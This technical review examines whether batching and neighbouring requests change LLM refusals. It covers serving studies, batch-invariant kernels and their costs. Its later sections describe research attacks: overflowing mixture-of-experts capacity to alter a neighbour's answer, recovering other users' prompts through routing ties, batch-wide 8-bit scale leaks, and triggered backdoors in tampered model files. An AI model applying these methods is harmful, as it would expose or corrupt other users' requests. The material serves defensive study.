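The 22.1 per cent figure is also an uncertain measure of dilution. Kadadekar calls it a scheduler-level rate, but the lab did not record the scheduler's batches. According to the summary report, the lab counted a run as confirmed when the target's processing time overlapped with the fillers'. A run that failed this check may still have shared a batch.

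The 22.1 per cent rate covers all 11,151 runs with fillers in the study, including a timing test in which the lab deliberately sent some requests up to a second apart, so it may not match the rate in the main phase. If every confirmed run belonged to the main phase's safety prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 44 per cent. It could also be lower than 22.1 per cent, and the corrected intervals would then need to be wider.

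Two signs suggest that more requests shared a batch than the lab could confirm. First, runs with fillers took noticeably longer on average than solo runs, as they would if the requests were competing for the same chip. Second, the same flips recurred across conditions. Eight prompt-model combinations changed to unsafe with benign fillers, and the lab's pairwise counts imply that 5 of the 8 also did so with jailbreak fillers and 6 with mixed ones. If a random 22 per cent of runs had shared a batch and the rest had behaved like solo runs, fewer than 2 of the 8 should have flipped again in each case.

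One weakness in that inference is that prompts with long answers spend more time on the server, so they have more chance both to overlap with fillers and to flip. The same few prompts could then recur even if most runs never shared a batch. The lab could have checked this by analysing only the confirmed runs, but it did not.

### Changing the timing, the target and the batching method

In one of the smaller tests, the lab varied how long the requests overlapped. It ran 200 safety prompts on the two Llama models under eight timings. The target and fillers arrived together, either the target or the fillers arrived first by 250, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, or they barely overlapped. If neighbouring requests weaken refusals, longer overlap should lead to fewer safe answers.

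The timing of the filler requests barely changed the number of safe answers. The smaller model gave 120 safe answers whenever the fillers arrived first or at the same time as the target, and 121 whenever the target arrived first or the overlap was minimal. The outcome for one prompt seems to have depended on whether the fillers were present at the start, which would be expected if its first token decided the outcome. The larger model gave between 147 and 150 safe answers, with no steady trend.

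The lab suggests that the scheduler may have cancelled out the delays and given all eight conditions the same overlap. This seems unlikely for the longer delays, because continuous batching admits requests between steps that take a small fraction of a second. However, the lab estimated overlap rather than measuring it. It assumed that an answer takes 3 seconds, but the smaller model's solo runs averaged 0.4 seconds, so a one-second delay would often have separated the requests completely. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of having fillers present at the start than about the effect of each additional moment of overlap. It also did not compare different kinds of filler.

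The lab also tested whether neighbouring requests make a model more likely to refuse a jailbreak. On both Llama models, it ran 120 jailbreak-type prompts alone, with benign fillers and with refusal-inducing fillers. Out of 480 comparisons with the solo runs, 2 answers changed, both towards unsafe. An operator could not expect to make jailbreaks less successful by surrounding them with requests that the model refuses.

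The last test compared continuous batching with static batching, an older method that uses fixed batches. Out of 200 answers from each model, one changed in the smaller model and none in the larger. The lab probably reused the simultaneous-arrival runs from the timing test for continuous batching, because the safe-answer counts match and it lists only 400 records for a comparison that would need 800. The result suggests that the scheduling method makes little difference at this batch size, but the test did not measure the effect of neighbours' content.

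### Scoring and other weaknesses

*Conclusive Report 138-143* defines a safety flip as a change in the automated scorer's label. The scorer labels an answer a refusal if it matches one of about 15 word patterns, such as "I cannot". It can miss reworded refusals and mislabel a harmful answer as a refusal because it opens with a warning. Nobody checked the composition study's flips by hand. In the batch-size experiment, where a reviewer did read the candidate flips, 73 per cent were scoring errors. At that rate, only about 4 of the composition study's 13 to 17 distinct unsafe flips would be genuine. The lab cautions that the rate may not carry over, but advises treating the study's flip counts as upper limits on real changes in behaviour.

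The accounts disagree about whether a language model also judged the answers. Banterhearts Research Lab first says in its report that it did not run a judge because judging every answer would have taken 8 to 20 hours of extra computing, but later lists a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Kadadekar says in the main text that the study relied on pattern matching, but in the appendix that a judge assessed the answers without knowing which fillers were present. Pattern matching alone is more likely, because the lab gave an explicit reason for leaving the judge out. Scoring errors would matter most when comparing batched requests with requests run alone. They should affect two kinds of batch about equally, though they could still hide a small difference between them.

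Another problem is that the filler lengths the lab reports are probably the lengths of the target prompts. The lab gives averages of 85.8 tokens for jailbreak fillers and 58.5 for benign ones, a difference of 47 per cent. But the sample sizes given with these averages, 2,859 for jailbreak batches and 1,404 for each of the others, are the numbers of target prompts. The jailbreak condition has more targets because it was the only batched condition that also included the knowledge and reasoning questions. If those questions averaged about 112 tokens, they would account for the whole difference in average length.

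The figure for mixed batches also looks wrong. It is 58.5 tokens, the same as for benign batches, but four benign fillers and three longer jailbreaks should average about 70. The real lengths of the fillers are therefore unknown. Jailbreak attempts are often long, so the jailbreak fillers were probably still longer than the benign ones, and the lab did not adjust for length. A difference in length could hide an effect of content or be mistaken for one.

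The report's history is also a reason for some caution. The lab retracted the first version because it simply reported no effect, left out the lean towards unsafe flips, and included statistics that could not be traced to the data. The replacement is more open about its limitations but still contains slips. For example, the lab says that comparisons between benign and other batches produced 12 unsafe and 10 safe flips, but the figures in its table add up to 14 and 12. The calculations here use the table.

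Finally, the experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind major commercial services, and none of the models used a mixture of experts. Batches held eight requests, while the lab says production batches hold 32 to 256. The experiment used one graphics card, one number format and greedy decoding. A larger batch could contain more jailbreaks and would use different kernels, so the results may not apply to larger batches.

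### A smaller test with more sensitive prompts

The same research programme had already tested the effect of neighbouring requests on a smaller scale. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) describes a rerun with 107 safety prompts per model, chosen because they were close to a model's boundary between safe and unsafe answers or because their answers had flipped in an earlier experiment. The same three models answered each prompt alone and alongside benign, adversarial or safety-related requests.

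The average safety scores were again nearly equal with benign and adversarial neighbours. Each Llama model scored the same in both cases, 0.528 for the smaller and 0.715 for the larger. Qwen scored 0.701 beside benign requests and 0.692 beside adversarial ones, a difference of one answer in 107. Across all three models, the difference was one answer in 321, or 0.3 percentage points. These prompts should have been the easiest to flip, so the small difference is more informative than it would be for ordinary prompts.

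The rerun also casts doubt on whether batching shifts answers towards unsafe ones. In the composition study, the larger Llama model had the most lopsided flips, with 12 towards unsafe and 1 towards safe across the four kinds of batch. In the rerun, its average score was slightly higher in every kind of batch (0.710 to 0.715) than alone (0.701). The prompts were different, and the changes in the rerun amount to only one or two answers, but the model did not shift in the same direction in both experiments.

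The two experiments used largely the same models, type of hardware and pattern-based scoring, so this is not an independent replication. Any shared fault would have affected both results.

### The verdict against routing

Banterhearts Research Lab concludes that operators do not need composition-aware routing, because it would add delay and complexity "with no measurable safety benefit at current evidence levels". It also says the practice could be expensive and intrusive, since operators would have to classify customers' requests. Kadadekar reaches the same conclusion, arguing that 31 flips and a 22.1 per cent verification rate are too weak to justify such routing.

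In its summary report, Banterhearts Research Lab estimates that quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, can affect safety about a hundred times as much as batching does. It therefore argues that an operator with limited time should test the quantized model before building a router. This is sensible advice, but a larger risk from quantization does not show that neighbouring requests are harmless.

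The verdict is reasonable, but the lean towards unsafe flips is largely irrelevant to routing. Benign neighbours produced it too, so even if further work confirmed it, it would be a reason to change how batches run. The better argument against routing is that replacing benign neighbours with jailbreaks changed 7 of 1,404 answers, almost evenly in both directions. This makes a large effect unlikely for small dense models in batches of eight, unless far fewer requests shared a batch than the lab's check suggests.

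The lab warns operators not to describe mixed batches as "proven safe". It recommends logging which requests share each pass through the model, and regularly running a fixed set of safety prompts both alone and in batches. If more than 75 per cent of the flips are from safe to unsafe over several rounds of testing, it advises operators to investigate.

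## Experiments on batch size, and the cost of removing its effect

In the composition experiment, the lean towards unsafe answers appeared with every kind of neighbour, which suggests that batching itself is the cause. Kadadekar reports this experiment as Study C, alongside Studies A, B and D, which also test how batching affects refusals. Together, the four studies show that batching does affect refusals, but less often than it first appeared and in no consistent direction. Existing serving software can remove the effect, but doing so adds between a few per cent and several times the normal response time.

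### Three small models on a laptop

Study A used the same three models as the composition experiment, on a laptop graphics card. Each model answered safety prompts and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions one at a time, then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The ordinary questions were a control, because their scores would change as often as the safety scores if batching disturbed all answers alike. Including some smaller tests, the study produced 31,410 scored answers, each from one serving condition. Safety scores changed in 0.51 per cent of comparisons, and scores on the ordinary questions changed in 0.14 per cent.

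Most of the changes on the safety side were not refusal flips, although the gap had suggested that safety training is especially fragile. *Technical Report 138 v2* breaks down 49 of the safety-side changes by task. TruthfulQA and BBQ, which test for misconceptions and stereotypes, account for 32. Another 5 came from a single prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and disappeared when the lab updated its scorer to recognise "can't" written with a curly apostrophe. The remaining 12 came from jailbreak-style prompts and were changes between refusing and complying, 8 towards compliance and 4 towards refusal. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 39 per cent of the time.

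The lab also repeated the batch-size test in its smaller rerun with sensitive prompts, adding 80 capability questions per model. Safety scores changed in 27 of 1,605 comparisons (1.68 per cent) and capability scores in 5 of 1,200 (0.42 per cent), which the lab presents as confirmation of the gap. Its rates for each task imply that 22 of the 27 safety changes were again on TruthfulQA and BBQ. On the prompts that test refusal, scores changed in 5 of 825 comparisons (0.6 per cent), which is too few to distinguish that rate from the capability rate. The rerun is also weak as a replication because the lab chose some of the prompts because they had flipped before, and those should tend to flip again on the same type of chip.

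A reviewer read 63 candidate flips from Study A and judged 17 of them (27 per cent) genuine. Banterhearts Research Lab gives an example of each outcome. In the genuine flip, a Llama model refused to explain lock-picking when it ran alone but began describing the tools when it ran in a batch of eight. In the other example, a model asked about explosives began with "I won't provide that information" when it ran alone, but began by calling explosives dangerous and illegal when it ran in the batch. The batched reply matched none of the scorer's patterns, so the scorer recorded compliance. The lab classes this as a scoring artefact because both replies refuse in substance. However, the batched reply goes on to mention the chemistry involved, and another reviewer might have called it a genuine flip.

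To estimate how often refusals really change, the lab multiplied its overall flip rate by the genuine share:

0.6% × 0.27 ≈ 0.16%

This is about one comparison in 600. Starting from Kadadekar's 0.51 per cent instead gives 0.14 per cent, the same as the uncorrected rate for the multiple-choice capability questions, where rewording should cause fewer artefacts. With the scoring corrected, Study A gives little reason to think that batching disturbs safety more than it disturbs anything else. The correction is rough because it relies on one person's reading, and with 63 cases, sampling error alone would allow the share of genuine cases to be anywhere from 18 to 39 per cent.

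The flips also largely cancelled out. In the batch-size test, the models complied with 36.5 per cent of harmful prompts when each ran alone and 36.8 per cent when they ran in batches. In a second test, the lab sent each batch as a single list of prompts so that the timing of separate requests could not affect the result. Compliance in that test fell from 25.7 to 25.4 per cent.

The lab used the second test to show that batching caused the flips. Safety scores changed in 0.80 per cent of cases, and the two methods agreed 99.4 per cent of the time about whether a prompt had flipped. Hardly any prompts flip, so even two unrelated sets of flips at these rates would agree about 98.7 per cent of the time. The methods picked out some of the same prompts, but far from all.

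### Fifteen models and no common direction

Study B repeated the batch-size test on more models, using a server graphics card that could hold larger ones. In a first group of seven, safety scores changed slightly more often than capability scores (0.63 against 0.47 per cent). In a second group of eight, chosen to balance four kinds of safety training, safety scores changed less often (0.85 against 1.09 per cent). Across all 15 models, the rates were 0.75 per cent for safety and 0.80 per cent for capability, so the gap in Study A does not generalise.

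Individual models differed much more, with safety flip rates ranging from 0 for a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model to 2.39 per cent for Phi-2. The type of safety training did not explain the spread (p = 0.942). An earlier version of the study reported that it did (p = 0.008), but three of the four categories in that version contained only one model each. Banterhearts Research Lab also tested three models of 7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, but the pooled figures exclude them.

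The direction of the flips also reversed in Study B, with 159 towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The lab puts the probability that this split arose by chance at one in a million, but that figure assumes every flip is independent. They are not, because the five comparisons for each prompt share one solo answer, a problem the composition experiment also had. The split is still good evidence against a general lean towards unsafe answers, since the counts would have to be wrong by a wide margin for there to be one.

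Banterhearts Research Lab's most practical finding is a correlation of 0.909 between how often a model's text changes under batching and how often its safety score changes. With only 15 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.65 to 0.97. The lab bases a quick screening test on this correlation, in which an operator runs about 150 prompts one at a time and again at the working batch size, then counts how many answers differ in any way. If more than 15 per cent differ, the lab predicts a safety flip rate above 1 per cent and advises extra monitoring.

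Some of the correlation is built in, because a score cannot change unless the text does. Scoring artefacts could add to it. Study B relied entirely on pattern matching, which has more chances to misclassify a refusal when a model rewords more answers. The screening test may therefore predict scoring errors as well as real flips. It is still worth running because it takes few resources, but a low result is weak evidence about a model that rarely refuses. One of the 15 models initially refused only 25 prompts, so few refusals could be lost.

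### The same candidates under invariant kernels

In Study D, Kadadekar took 55 rows from Study A whose scores had changed and ran each twice on an H100, a data-centre chip. With standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 scores flipped and 25 of the texts changed. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, none of the scores or texts changed.

This evidence that rounding causes the flips does not depend on the scorer, since the texts themselves were identical. But it does not establish how many of the 22 flips were real changes of behaviour, because invariant kernels also remove flips in which a refusal was only reworded. If the earlier review's proportion held here, about 6 of the 22 would be real.

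Study D also shows that the flips depend heavily on the hardware. All 55 rows had flipped on the laptop, but only 22 flipped on the H100, and only 15 of those flipped in the original direction. An operator therefore can't rely on a list of fragile prompts compiled on a different machine.

The proportion of 22 in 55, or 40 per cent, is not an estimate of how often refusals flip in service. Kadadekar chose those rows because they had flipped before. The rate for all prompts would be

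c · P(flip | candidate) + (1 − c) · P(flip | other)

where c is the share of prompts that are candidates. Study D measured only P(flip | candidate). Suppose candidates make up 0.5 per cent of prompts. At a 40 per cent flip rate, they add 0.2 percentage points to the total. If the remaining prompts flipped only 0.3 per cent of the time, they would add another 0.3 points, more than the candidates do. Nobody has run those prompts on the H100. Banterhearts Research Lab accepts that Study D leaves its estimate of 0.16 per cent unchanged, and lists a test on unselected prompts as work still to do.

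### Larger models and ordinary tasks

Studies A, B and D provide little evidence about the large models behind commercial services. The best evidence on those comes from Xin and colleagues, although they tested school maths problems instead of refusals. Their study, published in November 2026, ran 1,319 problems through SGLang, an open-source serving program similar to vLLM, on four H100s. They repeated the test with 8 requests running at once, with 64, and with all the problems submitted together, changing nothing else.

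For a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Accuracy hardly changed across the three loads. Qwen scored between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent, and Llama between 94.6 and 94.9.

The effect also occurs in bigger models. The final answer changed on 2.5 per cent of problems for Qwen and 1.2 per cent for Llama, more often than capability scores changed in Study A. The comparison is rough, because a long worked solution has many more points at which a near tie can occur than a multiple-choice question does. The steady accuracy is consistent with Study A, in which individual answers changed but the totals did not.

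In a software agent, such a change can lead to a different action. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that asked a model to call an external tool. Changing the batch layout changed the call in two of them.

### How serving engines remove the effect

Running every request alone would remove the effect of batch size, but it would be too slow for most operators. On Study A's laptop, the smallest Llama model completed 47.5 answers a second in batches of 32 and 1.8 a second without batching. Every practical method therefore keeps batching and holds part of the arithmetic constant.

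Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in September 2025, and vLLM and SGLang have since added modes based on the same principle. The engine uses one kernel for each operation and no longer splits long sums among idle processors when the batch is small. Gond and colleagues measured the effect on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the model's running time. The standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations a second, and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion.

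LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. After generating, say, 64 tokens for a protected request, it runs them through the model again in a pass with a fixed shape. It releases the tokens that match, up to the first mismatch. There it uses the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and resumes generating. It also replaces the request's cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, since small errors in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens. The operator can choose which requests to protect.

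The overhead depends on how often the fast path is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18 per cent of tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 24 per cent on a 32-billion one and 45 per cent on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They suggest that in the mixture-of-experts model a rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks, which changes the result much more.

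CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, prefills each prompt by itself and then decodes requests together in a batch with a fixed number of slots (256 in their tests), filling empty slots with dummy tokens. Because the batch shape stays constant, CoRun can keep the standard kernels. The method suits large jobs that keep the slots full, but it is a poor fit for a quiet chat service. With only one request running, CoRun was slower than vLLM's invariant mode once it had more than 64 slots to pad.

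BlockLock keeps the shape of a batch fixed. It sorts prompts into length classes and pads each prompt to the width of its class, so a protected request always occupies a row of the same width in a batch with the same number of rows, while its neighbours' text and length can vary. Unlike CoRun, it processes several prompts together. Its guarantee is narrower than that of invariant kernels, because the answer may still change if the operator changes the number of rows. Qi and colleagues tested it only on dense models.

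**Pinned kernel selection.** Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels and makes the choice among them independent of the batch. It analyses the selection code to find the few values through which the batch can influence the choice, and replaces them with constants. For the Qwen model above, nine constants were enough. Detent then tests different settings for the constants on a sample of the operator's traffic and keeps the fastest. This tuning took 10 to 19 minutes per kind of workload.

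### What the methods cost

Each of the four research groups compared its own method with an engine's standard settings and built-in invariant mode. A figure of 2× means twice as long as under standard settings.

| Method | Model | Hardware | Baseline and measure | Built-in invariant mode | Method's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One H100 | Standard SGLang, median time per request at 12 requests a second | 2.2× | 1.03× with 2% of requests protected |
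| CoRun | Qwen3, 235 billion | Not reported | Standard vLLM, one decode step for 32 requests | 4.6× | 1.7× |
| BlockLock | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion | One GPU | Standard vLLM, time to finish four requests | 2.3–2.4× | 1.05–1.07× |
| Detent | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One H100 | Standard SGLang, median time per request at 12 to 18 requests a second | 1.39–1.49× | 1.04–1.05× |
| Detent | Llama 3.1, 70 billion, and Qwen3, 30 billion | Four H100s | Standard SGLang and vLLM, time per output token | 1.67–10.3× | 1.04–1.17× |

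The figures for the built-in modes vary so widely partly because they measure different things. A decode step takes a fixed amount of work, so CoRun's 4.6× slowdown is almost entirely due to slower arithmetic. Time per request also includes waiting, and when requests arrive faster than a server can handle them, the wait grows for as long as the test lasts. Xin and colleagues say their most extreme comparisons with Detent come from such overloaded runs. When they lowered the load to a level each mode could sustain, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

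The slowdown also depends on the software version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's invariant mode took 2.2 times the standard mode's median time at 12 requests a second and 3.7 times at 18. Xin and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and similar hardware but a newer version of SGLang, and found that it took at most 1.49 times as long. They also report that the invariant mode processes requests 1.76 times as fast in the newer version. Banterhearts Research Lab judged that invariant inference was not worth losing about 34 per cent of throughput for most applications, but that judgement needs revisiting if the loss is now nearer 5 per cent.

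The low figures for the research systems hold only under certain conditions. BlockLock's 5 to 7 per cent applies to short prompts of similar length. In one group of code-editing requests, run on different software, padding raised the total time by 44 per cent. Detent is fast only while traffic resembles the sample it was tuned on. With constants chosen for short chats, the Qwen model took 4.17 times as long to handle long documents as it did with constants suited to them.

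LLM-42's 3 per cent figure applies when 2 per cent of requests need protection. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to their newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent. When both protected every request, LLM-42 took 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as Detent. When LLM-42 protected only 2 per cent of requests and Detent protected all of them, LLM-42 still took 15 to 20 per cent longer. The comparison comes from Detent's developers, but their version of LLM-42 performed within about 1 per cent of the original on the same online tests.

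### A pool for reproducible refusals

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 because one request that needs reproducible output can slow every other request in its batch. They ran ten ordinary requests on SGLang, which produced 845 tokens a second in total. Adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed reproducible output, the engine had to run the whole batch with invariant kernels, and the total fell to about 415, a drop they put at 56 per cent. Each user's speed fell from roughly 85 tokens a second to 38, including for the ten who had not asked for reproducible output.

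This is an argument for separating requests by whether they are safety-sensitive, rather than by whether they look like jailbreaks. An operator could run batch-invariant kernels on one pool of servers, send safety-sensitive requests there, and leave everything else on faster servers. Inside the pool, a sensitive question could share a batch with any other requests, including jailbreaks, because they would no longer affect the rounding.

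Classification would also be easier than under composition-aware routing, because the classifier would need to recognise only sensitive requests. A jailbreak that slipped into the pool would do no harm, and a sensitive request that the classifier missed would be handled as it is today. The two schemes would therefore need different routers, and evidence for one does not support the other.

Whether the pool is worthwhile depends on how expensive invariance is. Suppose a share s of requests needs it, and an invariant server needs k times as much hardware for the same work. Running every request with invariant kernels multiplies the hardware bill by k. Using a separate pool multiplies it by

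(1 − s) + s · k

ignoring the efficiency lost by splitting traffic. In the experiment with eleven requests, k was 931/415, or about 2.2, and s was 1/11. The separate pool comes to 1.11 times the ordinary bill, against 2.2 times for making everything invariant, so separation saves half the hardware.

The calculation is different for Detent, whose throughput was 93 to 95 per cent of the standard engine's when Xin and colleagues submitted all 1,319 maths problems at once. That makes k about 1.06 or 1.07, so a separate pool could save no more than 6 or 7 per cent, and smaller batches might cancel that saving. Gond and colleagues warn that running deterministic and ordinary requests through separate kernels would fragment batches and complicate scheduling. An operator who can get invariance with so little loss of throughput would do better to use it on every server and do without the classifier.

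### What invariance leaves unchanged

Batch invariance ensures that customers get the same refusal behavior the operator tested, whether or not that behavior is good. One model refused the lock-picking question when it was run alone but answered it in a batch of eight. With invariant kernels, the model would give the same reply every time, but that reply could be either a refusal or an answer, because the invariant order of addition is just one of many possible orders. If flips in the two directions roughly cancel, as the totals in Study A suggest, switching to invariant kernels would leave the overall number of unsafe answers about the same.

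Batch-invariant kernels make refusals easier to test. Kadadekar recommends checking refusals at the batch size and with the kernels that the operator will use, since a test on single requests may not match the service. With continuous batching, even that covers only some of the batch shapes in which a prompt might run. With invariant kernels, one run per prompt is enough. If the model complies with a harmful request in testing, the developers can also reproduce the failure, fix it and confirm the fix.

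That assurance covers only the exact prompt tested. A customer who adds a word or asks the same question later in a conversation gives the model different input, which may change the result if the model was close to evenly split between refusing and answering. The assurance also holds only with greedy decoding or a fixed random seed. A service that samples tokens without a fixed seed would keep the same probabilities from batch to batch but could still refuse one customer and answer the next.

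Any change to the system can also alter its calculations. Xin and colleagues promise matching output only for the same model, deployment and set of constants, and Detent produced different text for some maths problems when they tuned it for a different load. If traffic changed, an operator would have to either accept slow responses or retune the system and repeat the safety tests. A new type of chip or a different number of GPUs per model would also mean repeating the tests.

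Using a single batch shape does not remove all variation. On an H100, Qi and colleagues found that the default attention software, from the cuDNN library, gave different outputs for the same prompt even when it ran alone. At the 280th step of one answer, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation stopped when they disabled that software.

Xin and colleagues found a gap in SGLang's invariant mode. Answers stayed the same from batch to batch when every request sampled its tokens at random with a fixed seed, but when one request used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most probable tokens, the other requests' answers changed in all 20 tests. An operator of an invariant pool would therefore have to control the sampling settings of every request admitted to it. Xin and colleagues also warn about storing intermediate results in 8 bits with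 one scale for the whole batch. That scale depends on the numbers in every row, so batch-invariant service requires a separate scale for each token or one fixed in advance.

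## Demonstrated channels through which a neighbour's content matters

In some systems, the content of one request can affect another, whereas in the batch-size experiments neighbouring requests changed answers only through the size and layout of the batch. These content effects provide the strongest technical case for separating requests. Researchers have found them in mixture-of-experts models that cap how many tokens each expert processes, in 8-bit arithmetic that uses one scale for the whole batch, in tampered model files, and in shared prompt caches. None of this work shows a neighbour making a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Attacks that exploit these effects also work with harmless-looking text, so a safety classifier would be a poor defence against them.

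### When an expert runs out of room

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to the k sub-networks, or experts, that score highest for it. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the others sit idle, so some designs cap the number of tokens an expert can process in one pass. A common rule is

capacity = C · k · T / n

rounded to a whole number, where T is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and C is a margin that the operator chooses. With C at 1, each expert has room for an average share of the tokens and no more.

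*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives an example with two requests and two experts. Each request has two tokens, each expert can process two, and the router scores Expert 1 highest for all four tokens. The server assigns tokens in order, so the first request fills Expert 1 and leaves no room for the second. Depending on the design, the server either sends the second request's tokens to Expert 2 or drops them, so they skip the expert and continue unchanged to the next layer.

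Now suppose the first request had contained different words, for which the router scored Expert 2 highest. In a design that drops tokens, the two cases compare as follows:

| Best expert for the first request | Expert 1 processes | Expert 2 processes | Result for the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | First request | Nothing | Loses both tokens |
| Expert 2 | Second request | First request | Keeps both tokens |

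The batch has the same shape in both cases, so this is an effect of content alone.

Hayes and colleagues tested the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. The target prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the attacker wrote the other seven requests in the batch. Each expert could process 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. The model initially gave "2" a probability of about 26 per cent and "1" about 20 per cent. The researchers then changed the attacker's text at random, keeping the changes that helped, until it filled one of the experts. That expert dropped the one token it had been processing from the target prompt, and "1" became the most likely answer.

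The attack needed favourable conditions. It failed on unmodified Mixtral, which has no cap by default, so Hayes and colleagues added one. It also failed when the target came first in the batch, or when each expert had room for at least half of the batch's tokens. The attacker could see the model's scores for each token and controlled every other request in the batch. If attackers sent half of a service's traffic and requests arrived at random, they would control all seven of the target's neighbours in a batch of eight less than 1 per cent of the time.

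Ordinary traffic could also fill an expert by accident under a cap this tight, without a malicious neighbour. Before the search began, the seven requests contained random tokens, which already took 37 of the expert's 38 places.

The best argument for composition-aware routing from this experiment rests on a conjecture by Hayes and colleagues that similar prompts tend to use the same experts. If that is right, jailbreak attempts about drugs would compete with the paracetamol question for the same experts, and moving those attempts to another pool would free some capacity. But the protected pool would also contain other people's questions about medication, which resemble the paracetamol question even more closely, so sorting by category could make the competition worse. Sorting also would not stop a deliberate attack, because the attacker's text did not have to ask for anything harmful.

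Removing the cap stops the attack. Hayes and colleagues also stopped it by shuffling the batch, by raising the margin, and by choosing experts at random in proportion to their scores, but they warn that these three measures offer no guarantee. They tested arithmetic in a model without instruction training, so how much a full expert would affect refusals is unknown.

### Reading a neighbour's prompt

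Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used a related weakness to recover another user's text. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. The attacker fills all but one of an expert's places, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie for the last place and their order in the batch decides which one gets it. The attacker can detect the tie by running the batch in both orders.

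The attack by Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words in full, using about 100 queries to the target model per token. But they ran only the first two layers of Mixtral, switched them to expert-choice routing, and rounded some internal values to make ties more likely. The secrets were common English words, which the attacker guessed one letter at a time. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could run the victim's prompt repeatedly beside new guesses. Yona and colleagues accept that the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

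A safety classifier would do little against this attack, because the attacker's guess has to repeat the victim's text and would probably receive the same label. Yona and colleagues recommend keeping each user's computation independent of the others in the batch, and adding randomness to make the ties harder to exploit.

### Do current models still cap their experts?

The best-documented recent open models appear not to cap the number of tokens each expert can process. DeepSeek-V3 balances the load on its experts in other ways and drops no tokens in training or inference, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for every stage from pre-training to inference, with "minimal performance overhead". Batch invariance rules out neighbours displacing a token from its expert, but it depends on the software as well as the weights,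 so it may not hold when another company hosts the model with different kernels. Companies with closed models rarely publish such details, and some of those models may still have caps.

Researchers still propose caps. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) adds one to a trained model to reduce delays from overloaded experts. Each expert keeps its highest-scoring tokens, so a neighbour's token can displace a lower-scoring one whatever their order in the batch. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) treats caps and dropped tokens as normal features of deployed image models and bases an attack on them.

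A newer group of proposals would let neighbours influence the choice of experts even without a cap. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) explains that at moderate batch sizes, the time a layer takes depends mainly on how many different experts the chip must fetch from memory. Each token needs only a few experts, but a batch may need nearly all of them. *XShare* (2026) puts the share at 62 per cent for a batch of 32 and 95 per cent for a batch of 64. The proposals save time by choosing experts for the batch as a whole. *BASE* (2026) fixes the number of experts, for example at 12, and selects the set that changes the layer's output least.

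Under such a budget, a token may lose its second-choice expert unless other requests also need that expert. Similar requests would need fewer experts between them, so grouping by topic might help, whereas it would probably do harm under a cap. Safety categories are only a rough guide to topic, though. These methods are research proposals, and an operator who adopted one would make the model's output depend on neighbouring requests, which it may not have done before. The simplest precaution is to rerun the refusal tests with the method switched on and several different mixes of neighbours.

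### One scale for the whole batch

Servers often store intermediate results in 8 bits to save time and memory. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the server chooses a step size that spreads those levels over the range of values it has to store. Suppose the values in a batch run from 0 to 12.75. Steps of 0.05 cover that range, so the server stores 0.34 as 0.35.

If another customer's request then produces a value of 25.5 and one scale covers the whole batch, the step has to double to 0.10. The server now stores the same 0.34 as 0.30, so the error grows from 0.01 to 0.04. With a separate scale for each token, only the tokens with large values would lose precision.

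In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) examined 1,680 publicly available model files from Hugging Face, all in ONNX, a standard format for moving models between programs. In 269 of them, information could pass between requests in a batch because an operator called DynamicQuantizeLinear sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. The researchers proved that another 361 files keep requests separate. For the rest, they neither found a leak nor proved separation. They describe the leak as potentially difficult to exploit, and did not measure whether it changes the models' answers.

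DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit format gives each short stretch of a token's values its own scale, so a neighbour cannot affect that scale. General-purpose serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang support several 8-bit formats, so an operator has to check that the one in use meets Xin and colleagues' condition on scales for batch invariance.

A batch-wide scale could flip a refusal in the same way as ordinary rounding, and its errors can be larger, so it could plausibly make δ, the extra harm from a neighbour's content, differ from zero. But nothing in the mechanism links large values specifically to jailbreaks, so sorting requests by category would leave the problem in place, while changing the scale removes it for every kind of request.

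### Tampered models

Küchler and colleagues mainly study deliberate sabotage. Someone who can alter a model before an operator loads it, for instance by uploading a modified copy to a public site, can add a few operations that stay inactive until a request contains a secret trigger. These operations then move data between requests in the same batch.

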